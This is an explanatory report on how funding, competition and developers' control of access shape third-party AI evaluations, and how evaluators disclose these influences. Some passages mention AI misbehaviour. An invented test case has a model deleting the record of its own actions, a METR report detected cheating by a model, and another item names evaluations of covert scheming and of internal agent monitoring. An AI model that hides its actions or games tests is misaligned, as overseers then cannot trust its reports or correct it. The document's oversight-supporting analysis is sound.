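# Disclosing how commercial, competitive and access pressures shape AI model evaluations

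## How AI models come to be tested, and where outside pressure enters

An AI model evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or what risks it carries. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the evaluator hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a computer system and instructs the model to find and return it. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK government's AI Security Institute describes using such exercises to measure hacking skill. It also uses question sets, experts who probe a model by hand, and studies that compare people working with a model to people using ordinary tools such as internet search.

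AI developers use evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release. They also cite the results to customers and governments as evidence of safety. The people who run the tests often depend on the developer for access to the model, free use of it, payment or permission to publish. That dependence can affect what they test and what the public learns. A disclosure statement is the part of an evaluation report that sets out the interests, access terms and approval rights behind the report, and what it omits.

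### Who runs evaluations, and what they need from developers

An evaluator is whoever runs the test. Six kinds are common:

- Developers test their own models during training and before release. They hold every version and need nobody's permission. The arrangement means that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury of the evaluation company Humane Intelligence put it in a keynote that Stanford HAI reported in *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).
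- Paid contractors run tests that a developer orders. They need the fee as well as the access, and the developer usually sets the question.
- Nonprofits such as METR and Transluce tend to bring their own questions and methods. They need the model before the public has it, enough use of it to repeat their tests, and staff at the developer who can explain odd results.
- University teams mostly test models already on sale, through the interface that developers offer to outside software. They need an account and often free credits. Researchers who probe a model risk losing access or facing legal threats. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recounts.
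- Government institutes have public money but still need cooperation. The AI Security Institute asks for a version of the model without trained refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, regular technical discussions and the developer's own test results.
- Leaderboard operators rank many models on the same test. They need a steady supply of new models, and some let developers try private variants, unreleased versions whose scores the public does not see.

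A third-party evaluation is a test run by someone other than the developer, whether or not the developer cooperates. Some documents define the term more narrowly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, for instance, counts contractors as a "second party", so it helps to check which definition an evaluator is using.

Testing a model before its public release (pre-deployment evaluation) requires the developer's consent. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests whether models covertly work against their developers' aims, says several companies have given this access voluntarily. The law is starting to change that. Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).

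Developers have ordinary reasons for limiting outside access to their models. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list leaks of design secrets, misuse of models without safeguards, demands on staff time and interference with release schedules. They think safeguards from other industries could address most of these concerns. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that speaks for developers, is more cautious and recommends giving assessors only the information they need. It also acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund their work.

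### One evaluation from first contact to publication

Suppose a nonprofit wants to know whether a developer's new models can break into company networks. The case is invented, but the steps are typical.

In March the nonprofit writes to the developer. The developer has two models nearly ready for sale and a stronger one that only its own staff use. It offers the nonprofit one of the two. This exchange determines which model will be tested. An evaluator may have a sensible rule for choosing models. The AI Security Institute, for example, concentrated in its first year on systems likely to match or surpass the best then available. But an evaluator can apply such a rule only to models it knows about and can access.

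In April the parties agree the access terms, which set out what the developer lets the evaluator use, for how long and on what conditions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues divide access into the model itself, information about it, and time. Each affects what a test can find. Safeguards left switched on may hide what the model could do without them, and the time available limits the kinds of test an evaluator can attempt. The AI Security Institute estimated that its lightest automated testing takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting, and that its deepest takes several weeks. Yet two evaluators had less than a week with one model that Anthropic released in 2025. The nonprofit in the example gets eight working days, with safeguards on.

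Testing takes place in May. The model completes three of 20 break-in tasks, and no earlier model had completed any of those three. It also deletes a record of its own actions. The nonprofit sends a draft to the developer because the contract contains an approval right, which is a developer's power to review a report and stop its publication in whole or part. OpenAI supports assessors in publishing detailed work "following confidentiality and accuracy review", and a review like this is an approval right only if the evaluator may not publish when the developer objects. In this example, the developer asks the nonprofit to leave the deletion out of the report until a fix is ready, and the nonprofit agrees, which is a choice about which results to publish.

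The nonprofit still has to decide how to word the result. "The model failed 17 of 20 tasks" and "the model completed three tasks that no earlier model could" describe the same result. The nonprofit leads with the failures, and the developer repeats that sentence in its launch announcement.

Three kinds of pressure could affect these choices. Commercial pressure comes from sales, fees and funding. Competitive pressure comes from rivals. Access pressure comes from wanting to gain or keep access to a model. The table illustrates each.

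| Choice | Commercial pressure | Competitive pressure | Access pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models to test | A developer pays only for tests of the product it is about to sell | A developer keeps back an internal model so that rivals cannot gauge its lead | An evaluator concentrates on the developers that offer early access |
| Under what conditions | A fixed launch date cuts testing to a few days | A developer withholds training details that a rival could copy | An evaluator accepts weak terms because the alternative is no test |
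| Which results to publish | A developer asks for a delay because a poor score could cost it a large customer | A developer releases only the comparisons that its model wins | An evaluator drops an embarrassing finding that it considers minor |
| How to word them | A contractor hoping for a second contract calls a failure "an area for improvement" | A developer presents a narrow lead over a rival as a clear one | An evaluator moves its harshest conclusion from the summary to an appendix |

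Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers largely control the whole evaluation process, including what is tested, who tests it, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. This describes testing by invitation or contract better than testing by a university team that buys ordinary access and publishes what it likes, although even that team can test only what developers sell.

The sequence has also begun to change. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outside evaluators often received the final version of a model shortly before release. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment, in which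 an outside evaluator gets access like that of the developer's own staff. METR and Redwood Research carried out a second at OpenAI in July and August, and both developers announced more that autumn. The same choices arise in embedded assessments. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected to the narrow scope of access at OpenAI, where assessors may publish after the company has removed confidential information.

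### Why influence needs no misconduct

Nobody in the invented case lied, made a threat or broke a rule. When the nonprofit drafted its summary, it hoped to test the developer's next model a year later, and only the developer could allow that. A harsh summary might have lost it that chance, and it risked little by writing a mild one, since outsiders would never see the harsher version. An evaluator that expects to need access next year has a reason to be cautious now, even if the developer has never raised the subject. That reason may be public-spirited, because an evaluator without access cannot warn anyone about the next model. To produce its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR relied on four developers for access to their most capable internal models.

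In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) take up the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that, even without explicit censorship, people who rely on industry's resources face an implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardise future access. They add that an evaluator may be free to publish and still rely on resources that someone else can withdraw. Their argument shows that evaluators have a motive to avoid such findings, but it does not measure how often they act on it.

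Kalkar and colleagues point out that financial ties and prior commitments can affect what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it, without conscious intent. Forensic science developed safeguards for this reason. Friendship can have a similar effect, and evaluators and developers' staff often share professional and social circles because the field is small. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that for auditors who work alongside employees "the staffers become almost your friends", which makes criticism harder.

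A conflict of interest is a financial or other stake that could bias an evaluator's judgment, whether or not it does, so declaring one is not an admission of wrongdoing. Developers that test their own models have an obvious conflict. NTIA, a US government agency, noted that organisations may judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. Kalkar and colleagues also have a conflict, since they belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation and argue for more of it. A stake can also make an evaluator harsher, for instance if they own shares in a rival developer.

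Evaluators that depend on a developer for access sometimes still publish worrying findings. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development, based on access Anthropic had granted. NPR reported that the assessment caused concern in the field. An evaluator's reliance on a developer gives readers reason to ask further questions, but is not enough by itself to reject the results.

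### How true results can add up to a false picture

A selection effect is a distortion that occurs when the results people see are not a fair sample of all the results. It can mislead readers even when every evaluator has been careful and honest.

Suppose six evaluators test whether a new model refuses to help with fraud. Each covers a different type of fraud and sends the model 100 requests. The model refuses 97, 96, 95, 71, 64 and 57 requests, respectively. The three evaluators with the highest figures publish their results. The other three are a contractor whose client wanted the work for internal use, a university team that lost access to the model before it could repeat the test, and a nonprofit that agreed to wait for a fix before publishing.

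In the three published tests, the model refused 288 of 300 requests, or 96%. Across all six tests, it refused 480 of 600, or 80%. It therefore helped with fraud in 20% of requests, five times the 4% in the published results. The published numbers are correct, and anyone who repeated those tests would confirm them, but they give a misleading overall rate because the other three tests were left out.

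A selection effect can begin well before publication. If developers offer outsiders only the models they expect to do well, even an evaluator that publishes everything will report on a flattering sample. Disclosing that six evaluators tested the model and three published would alert readers to the missing results, though they still could not work out the 80%.

### Disclosing influence, removing it, and disclosing test methods

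Disclosing an influence does not remove it, since an evaluator that reports its fee has still been paid. Removing the influence requires changing the arrangement, for example by having someone else pay the evaluator.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit. Others involved in the audit may keep their equity but should disclose it. The rule is looser for them because many experts own shares in AI companies. The paper also recommends cooling-off periods, which are required gaps before staff move between an auditor and a company it audits.

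Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) counts evaluators as independent if they hold no equity in the developer and do not depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could fully meet the financial part of that test and still need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. As long as developers can refuse permission, pre-deployment evaluators will face some access pressure, and the most they can do about it on their own is disclose it.

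In Apollo Research's pilot with OpenAI, for example, OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). NPR reported that, under one condition, if an OpenAI employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's staff, they must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with that person. Apollo can describe this rule, which helps readers interpret its findings, but it must still follow it.

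Disclosing influence is also separate from disclosing test methods. Evaluators have good reason to keep some questions and procedures private, since a developer that obtained them could prepare its model for the test. The AI Security Institute wants developers to guarantee that they will not log its tests, and wants to share enough to earn trust without revealing its full methodology. An evaluator can keep such details private and still state who paid, what access it had and who could stop publication. It could also publish every question and line of code without telling readers that the developer approved the text.

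## Declaring money, free access and other interests

A declaration of interests lists what an evaluator stands to gain or lose from its results. It should cover the organisation and the people who did the work. The table gives seven kinds of interest, with wording an evaluator might use. The figures are invented.

| Interest | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Who paid, how much, for what, and whether the amount depended on the results | "The developer paid us $80,000 for this test. The fee did not depend on the results." |
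| Free model use | Its value at list price, and whether it also covered other work | "The developer gave us model use worth about $200,000. We spent a quarter of it on other research." |
| Grants and gifts | Donors with ties to a developer, and their share of income | "Employees of the developer gave 12% of our income last year." |
| Investments | Stakes that link the evaluator, its owners and any developer | "A fund that owns 15% of our company also owns shares in the developer." |
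| Staff shareholdings | Who holds shares or options, and whether they worked on the test | "One engineer holds shares in the developer and took no part in the test." |
| Customers | Other business with the developer or its rivals | "The developer also buys training data from us." |
| Competing products | Anything the evaluator sells that competes with what it tested | "We sell a coding assistant that competes with two of these models." |

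When an evaluator discloses a fee, it helps to give the fee as a share of the evaluator's income as well as the amount. A fee of $80,000 is a quarter of the income of an evaluator with an annual income of $320,000, but about 0.1% for one with $70 million. An evaluator should also write "none" where it has nothing to declare. If a report does not mention shareholdings, readers cannot tell whether the staff own no shares or nobody asked them.

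Evaluators can easily leave free model use out of a disclosure because they don't pay for it. Developers charge for their models by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. An evaluator that uses 40 billion free tokens of a model priced at $5 per million has received $200,000 worth of service.

### Opposite policies on payment

METR and Apollo Research both test advanced models for dangerous behaviour, but they disagree about whether developers should pay them.

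Donations fund METR. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and a contract with the European AI Office brings in a small part of its income. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. It says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have supplied access and tokens.

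METR's work includes assessing developers' arguments about the safety of their own models. In a 2025 fundraising post, METR said that it puts independence and trustworthiness first, and that this limits the funding it will take. It also says that independent funding lets it pursue the research it thinks most promising.

This policy is expensive. METR competes with AI companies for staff, and the same post described fundraising as a constraint on hiring. Donors have so far met the cost. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a group of philanthropic funders, and an August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* reported commitments of around $71 million in six months. An evaluator without donors on that scale would struggle to adopt the same policy.

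The free tokens are the main weakness. Companies pay METR no fee that they could cut after a harsh report, but they can stop supplying tokens, which METR also uses for its general research. METR's funding page doesn't state what the tokens are worth, so readers cannot judge how much METR would lose if one company withdrew. The page also doesn't give amounts for individual donors. METR may have good reasons for keeping some of this private. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to tightly restricted, which apply to information about funding and developer relationships as well as to unreleased models.

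Anthropic's test of independence rules out dependence on a developer. Whether free tokens make METR dependent is a question of how many it uses and whether it could afford to buy them.

Apollo Research generally asks the organisations it works for to pay fair market value. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it sets four limits:

- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
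- It takes no other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- It recuses anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that organisation's evaluation, meaning that the person takes no part.
- It refuses work that would misrepresent its research or results.

Apollo argues that evaluation should grow into an established industry, which requires fair pay for evaluators. It treats payment by the client as a stopgap until other mechanisms become practical. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes one such mechanism, a common fund that developers would pay into.

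Because of the ban on pay tied to results, a developer that dislikes a report must still pay Apollo the agreed fee. But it can hire another evaluator the next year, and Apollo would then lose income as well as access. The published norms do not give Apollo's fees or how much of its income comes from each developer. They also do not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the recusal rule covers, for example, an employee whose spouse owns shares.

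Apollo's arrangement is easier to declare precisely, though, because a contract sets the fee, while METR would have to estimate the value of its tokens. Apollo also refuses other grants and investments, so a reader who knew the fee would know most of what the developer had given.

OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors and that some decline it, depending on their philosophy. Compensation can be direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, and OpenAI says payment never depends on the results. It does not list which assessors accepted compensation or in what form, so readers have to learn that from each assessor.

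OpenAI's definition of compensation includes model credits, while METR mentions its free tokens separately and reports no funding from AI companies. Neither is hiding anything, but readers who know only that METR takes no money from AI companies could miss a valuable benefit, while those who know only that OpenAI compensates assessors could wrongly assume that METR receives a fee. An evaluator can prevent both mistakes by stating what it received, such as cash or credits, and who provided it.

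### Gifts from developers' employees

An evaluator can turn down a company's money and still take donations from its employees. Many of them own shares in the company, so a damaging report could cost them money. They may also be donating because the company's technology worries them. Readers cannot tell which motive applies, and a donor may have both.

METR has changed its position on donations from individual employees of AI developers. In the 2025 post, it was open to them if the donors were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. It listed this as an example of conflicting incentives. By November 2026, its website stated that it could not accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees", and METR's *Why donate?* included the same rule in December. The words "at the direction of" matter because a donor can often ask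 a charity or fund to pass money on under its own name.

The donation page gives no reason for the change. METR's success in raising money during 2026 may have made the refusal easier to afford. A METR report from 2025 and one from December 2026 fall under different rules, which is a good reason to put a date on every declaration.

Transluce, another nonprofit evaluator, accepts these gifts and publishes their size. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, OpenAI employees provided 6% of its revenue in 2025 and Anthropic employees 32%, all as unrestricted donations. It received nothing directly from developers as organisations. The policy allows paid evaluations, although Transluce had done none when it last updated the document. If it does one, it will disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same.

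Readers learn much more from these percentages than they would from a list of donors' names. They can see that people with a personal connection to just two developers supplied 38% of a year's revenue, but not how many people gave. If most of the 32% came from a single Anthropic employee, Transluce would have more reason to worry about upsetting that person than if it came from 50 people giving similar amounts.

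### Jobs, friends and donors' own investments

Transluce wrote its policy to meet AEF-1, a standard that requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict of interest policy. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, issued the standard. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 leaves large gaps. Its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. It is lenient about family, friends and colleagues, and it lets donors hold stakes in AI companies without disclosing them. It requires evaluators to disclose when a competitor owns part of them, but does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. He gives the hypothetical example of a man who leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and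 founds an evaluator with money from their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the AI company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a much better-paid job there.

The story is extreme, but most of the interests in it would take one sentence each to declare. A pending job offer deserves particular attention because it is the easiest to forget. An evaluator that asks staff about their interests only when they join will miss an offer that arrives during a test, so it needs to ask again before publication.

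Evaluators also have ties to one another. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman points out that a METR board member and former chief operating officer was earlier a founding adviser to Transluce, and that many of the forum's members grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. When two of these evaluators agree, readers may be getting less independent confirmation than they think, although the ties don't make the findings wrong.

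Friendships are harder to declare than money, but METR has disclosed in a report that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. Gyges (2026), who quotes the report in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, praises METR's candour but thinks the disclosure understates the problem. Gyges argues that METR as an organisation would probably have to recuse itself if its staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be.

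METR's note applies to its staff in general. Readers would learn more if METR disclosed whether anyone who worked on that report had a close relationship with someone at the company. It could do this without naming either person. METR could also keep such people off the evaluation, but in a small field that might exclude those who know the most about the systems.

### FrontierMath: a funder that could see the questions

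The FrontierMath case shows what can go wrong when a declaration comes late. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit research organisation, released a benchmark called FrontierMath, a fixed set of original and very difficult mathematics problems for comparing models. The best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch first disclosed OpenAI's involvement the same day, by updating its paper on the benchmark to acknowledge the company's support.

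People who noticed the acknowledgement asked questions, and in January 2025 Epoch explained the arrangement. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions Epoch would hold back. Epoch was still completing that set a month after OpenAI announced its score.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that the contract had barred Epoch from revealing who funded it, or that OpenAI had access to the problems, until around the launch of o3. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians who wrote problems that an AI company was paying, and it had not named the company. Besiroglu called the lack of transparency a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. Nat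 McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company had not used FrontierMath to train o3 or guide its development, and had not obtained the problems for testing until long after it had fixed the training data.

Nothing in these statements suggests that OpenAI cheated. But someone reading about the score in December would have wanted to know that OpenAI had funded the test and, more importantly, that it had access to the questions and answers. Companies fund many useful tests. But a company that holds the questions and answers can prepare its model for them, and outsiders had only OpenAI's word that it had not. A declaration that mentioned only the funding would have omitted the main reason for caution.

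Epoch responded by creating the held-back set, which can be used to check whether a model does unusually well on problems whose solutions its developer has seen. It also promised to tell contributors more clearly from the start who was paying, who could see their work and how it would be used.

An evaluator can declare only what its contract allows. Under the illustrative contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025, the terms of the agreement are confidential, so an evaluator with such a contract might need permission even to state its fee. It should ask for that permission before signing, while it can still turn down the contract.

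Epoch AI also publishes *Funders*, which lists the month and amount of each donation of $70,000 or more, including $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 and $70,000 for FrontierMath in March 2025. This is more detail than METR gives. But a list of donations need not include companies that commission benchmarks, because they are customers. An evaluator that takes both donations and commissions should publish a list of each.

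### Companies that sell training data and rank models

Some companies employ experts to write the examples that developers use to train their models. A few of these companies also test models and publish rankings, so they evaluate their own customers' products.

*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) discusses Scale AI, which sold data to developers including OpenAI and Cohere and ranked their models on its SEAL leaderboard. Bansal and Maini acknowledge that rankings based on private questions have advantages. Models learn from huge amounts of internet text, so a public test may measure whether a model has already seen the answers. A company that keeps its questions secret avoids this problem and can also pay experts to write better ones.

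They warn that a company that sells a developer both training data and evaluations has a financial reason to choose questions that suit its customer's model. Outsiders would find this hard to detect because the questions are secret. They also warn that if the same experts write the training examples and later judge the answers, they may prefer models that have learned to write like them, even when money plays no part and everybody acts in good faith.

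Bansal and Maini tested this second idea with a simulation. They used two AI models of similar ability, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as stand-ins for the experts at two data companies. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one new model on each set of answers. Both new models then responded to 805 fresh requests, and for each request GPT-4o and Claude each chose which of the two responses it preferred.

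GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred it only 39.1% of the time. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, a scoring system from chess that many AI leaderboards use. GPT-4o's choices gave the model a rating of 1003, and Claude's gave it 959. Changing the judge alone caused this 44-point gap, which is larger than the 5-to-20-point leads that developers have publicly boasted about.

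The experiment is better evidence that the effect can exist than of its size in practice. A language model has a consistent style and tends to favour its own writing. A real data company employs many people with different tastes, which could weaken the effect, although shared style guides could strengthen it. The simulation also does not test the danger from financial interests, because neither simulated company had anything to gain.

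Bansal and Maini suggest that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement", and that data companies separate the staff who sell from the staff who evaluate, as financial firms must sometimes do. Their own experiment suggests that readers would need to know not only who an evaluator's customers are, but also whether the people who judged the models had written training data for any of them.

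### Two detailed statements and what readers can check

Two benchmark papers from 2026 contain unusually full statements of interests. Both ranked models that anyone could pay to use, so neither needed special access from a developer.

Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB²*, tested eleven AI systems on 128 office tasks, such as reading spreadsheets and querying databases. All three work for Iterate.ai, which sells AI systems to businesses, and competitors sell several of the systems that they ranked. They report that:

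- Iterate.ai paid the whole cost of running the models, $245.99.
- No vendor gave them credits, discounts, free use or early access.
- They did not consult or notify any vendor, or offer a right of reply before publication.
- They tested no Iterate.ai product.

The list is useful because it is specific. Any vendor that had given the team free credits could publicly contradict it, whereas "The authors declare no conflicts" would be almost impossible to disprove. The small bill also makes the list more believable, since a company has little reason to seek sponsorship for a $246 expense. It also shows that an evaluator with little money can run at least a short test of models already on sale without accepting free access.

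The authors explain that leaving out their own product does not eliminate their conflict of interest. Iterate.ai originally built the test to decide whether its own systems were ready for release. Its staff chose the scenarios and wrote the correct answers with those systems in mind, so the test may reward whatever Iterate.ai's products do well. The paper concedes that no design choice can remove this conflict.

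Stenstrom and colleagues promise to release their scoring code, worked examples and the records behind their tables, so readers can check some of the work. Because some providers restrict testing, the records include the terms of service of every provider used, with dates and web addresses. One provider's public terms prohibit all benchmarking, so the paper omits its name and marks the affected result as impossible for an outsider to reproduce. But the 128 tasks and their answers remain private, so readers cannot check whether the questions favour systems like Iterate.ai's, which is where the conflict of interest matters most. Stenstrom and colleagues acknowledge this problem, describing a private test set as "unfalsifiable by the reader".

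In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) asked 28 models 142 questions about Australian medical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds and what doctors may bill for. Epstein is a general practitioner who worked alone and without outside funding. He paid list prices for 25 of the models through a reseller and used a paid Anthropic subscription for the other three. He holds no shares in the vendors, has no other financial relationship with them, and contacted none of them before publication.

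He does declare two interests that a standard form might have missed. He runs a consultancy that could sell advice on the safety of medical AI, so publicity for the benchmark could bring it work. Before testing began, he had also decided that the project would continue if the leading model clearly fell below a set accuracy, which gave him a reason to want a poor result. He set that threshold at 90%, then raised it to 95% in September 2026 after seeing results, which made it easier for the model to fall short.

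Readers can use the leading model's score to check whether this affected the outcome. The model answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%, with an uncertainty range of 87.1% to 96.0%. Under Epstein's rule, a model fails only if that whole range is below the threshold. Both 90% and 95% are within the range, so the verdict is "undecided" with either threshold.

The result is fragile, however. If two of the answers Epstein marked as correct were wrong, the range would become 85.3% to 94.9%, and models would fail at the new threshold but remain undecided at the old one. Epstein wrote every answer key himself, and in October he found that one relied on outdated guidance for rheumatic fever. Correcting it raised the leader's score from 126 to 127, which moved the result further from the verdict that would have kept the project going.

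Readers can ask Epstein for the scoring code and 30 of the questions. He keeps the other 112 private so that developers cannot train on them, and he does not share the models' raw answers. Readers therefore have to rely on Epstein, whose interests the statement describes, for most of the answer keys. He plans to have two other general practitioners review the keys, but they had not done so when he published the results.

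## Recording which models were tested and what access was given

Readers may know who paid for an evaluation but not why it covers four particular models. A developer may have refused access to a fifth, or the evaluator may have been unable to afford it. The evaluator can explain such gaps by publishing the list of models it chose from.

### The list behind a choice of models

Suppose a university team wants to compare how well AI models find errors in company accounts. On April 1 it lists the top eight models in a public ranking, and it later publishes this table with its results.

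| Model | Request to developer | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | None needed | Tested | The team bought access at list price |
| D | Free credits, April 2 | Tested | The developer gave $3,000 of credits |
| E | Early access, April 2 | Refused | The developer said it had no staff to support the test |
| F | Early access, April 2 | No answer | The team sent two reminders |
| G | None made | Unaffordable | The test would have cost $14,000, and the team had $5,000 |
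| H | None made | Barred by contract | Terms dated March 1 prohibit publishing benchmark results |

The team considered eight models, made requests about three and tested four. If it published only the four scores, readers might assume that the top scorer was the best model available. The table shows that the most expensive model is missing, and that D was included partly because its developer paid for the test, while nobody paid to test G.

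The team should write and date its list of candidate models before testing starts. Otherwise it could drop a model after seeing a poor score and claim never to have considered it. It should also state the rule it used to draw up the list, and record refusals separately from unanswered requests, since an email may not have arrived.

Naming a developer that refused could make the next request harder, and the existence of an unreleased model may be confidential. In either case, the team can give numbers without names: "We asked three developers for help, and one agreed." Readers should not treat a refusal as a sign that a developer has something to hide, because a shortage of staff is a common reason.

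### METR's fifteen reports

METR publishes a list of its model evaluation reports and marks each one as a partnership with the developer or as having no company involvement. The November 2026 copy has 15 entries, dated from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve are partnerships: seven on OpenAI models, three on Anthropic models and two on models from both companies. The other three date from February to June 2025 and cover Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family.

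Access probably explains much of this pattern. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to cooperate. DeepSeek and Alibaba had published their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so anyone with suitable computers could run the models without asking. But METR could also have bought access to Google's or xAI's models, and the list includes no report on either company's models. The list doesn't give a reason. METR may have lacked time, thought those models were less capable, or published its results elsewhere.

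The list also covers only part of METR's work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* drew on access from four developers, and METR says xAI has also supplied access and tokens. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) discusses a METR evaluation of GPT-5.4, which is not on the list. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that METR has tested models from only four companies.

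The word "partnership" does not show that METR went easy on a developer, either. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the twelve, METR said it had detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The list does show that METR's separate reports on American models all cover developers that cooperated with the test. Readers could tell whether that was METR's preference or the developers' if a short note beside each entry gave the reason for choosing the model and listed any models that METR asked for and did not get.

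### Contract terms and account bans

An evaluator that buys access must still accept the seller's terms. In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as they stood in November 2025 and found substantial differences.

Some companies' terms restrict benchmarking directly. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause from Luma AI, which makes video models, against publishing "benchmarks or performance information about the Services". According to the site, the terms of Fireworks AI, which runs other developers' models for customers, prohibit competitive benchmarking. A clause like Luma AI's might let an evaluator run a test but not publish the results. Under a ban on competitive benchmarking, a university team would have to work out whether it counted as a competitor.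 Companies can change their terms at any time, so an evaluator that leaves out a model because of such a clause should quote the clause and give the date it was read.

On the business benchmark IB², the model Qwen3.6-27B got different scores through different hosting companies. It scored 26 out of 100 through DeepInfra, 62 through CoreWeave and 68 through a provider that Stenstrom and colleagues did not name because its contract bans benchmarking. DeepInfra accepted only four images per request when the test needed thirteen, and CoreWeave cut off long answers. Each score comes from a single run, so the exact differences are uncertain. Still, a reader who wanted to use the best-scoring provider would need the name missing from the paper. These differences are also a good reason to record which company ran a model, as well as the model's name.

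PPC Land's *Legal experts warn AI terms of service may prove unenforceable in court* reports that Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, and Peter Henderson, a professor at Princeton, argue that AI companies would have difficulty enforcing many of the restrictions in their terms of service. But a company can still stop a test by closing the tester's account, without going to court.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside testers. Some testers try to get around a model's safeguards ("jailbreak" it) to see what it will then do. The developers' terms generally prohibited this, and companies sometimes suspended researchers who reported flaws. Developers may have changed their policies since the brief appeared.

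The brief proposes a safe harbor, which would protect people who test models in good faith from bans and legal action. Security researchers who test ordinary software already have something similar, through companies' own promises, accepted rules for reporting flaws and guidance from the US Justice Department. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as good faith, because a criminal and a researcher may send a model the same requests. If the developer decides, a tester with embarrassing results still has reason to worry. A safe harbor also wouldn't help an evaluator that cannot afford the model or needs it before release. It would help most with models already on sale, where the evaluator only needs the developer not to interfere.

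### Old models in published research

Many researchers test models that are well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured this gap in *Frontier Lag*. They searched a database of academic papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They kept the 18,574 that tested a named language model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law and coding, and used an AI model to extract details from each title and abstract.

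In the 12,668 papers where the comparison was possible, the best model tested scored a median of 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That gap is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. About one paper in six tested the best model available. The gap grew by about four points a year.

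The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Only 18% of the papers whose full text the researchers could read gave the date of testing. For the rest, the researchers assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap rose to 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and fell to 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was 3.52 points, a third of the headline number. Those papers may come from unusually careful teams, so their figure could be too low for the field as a whole.

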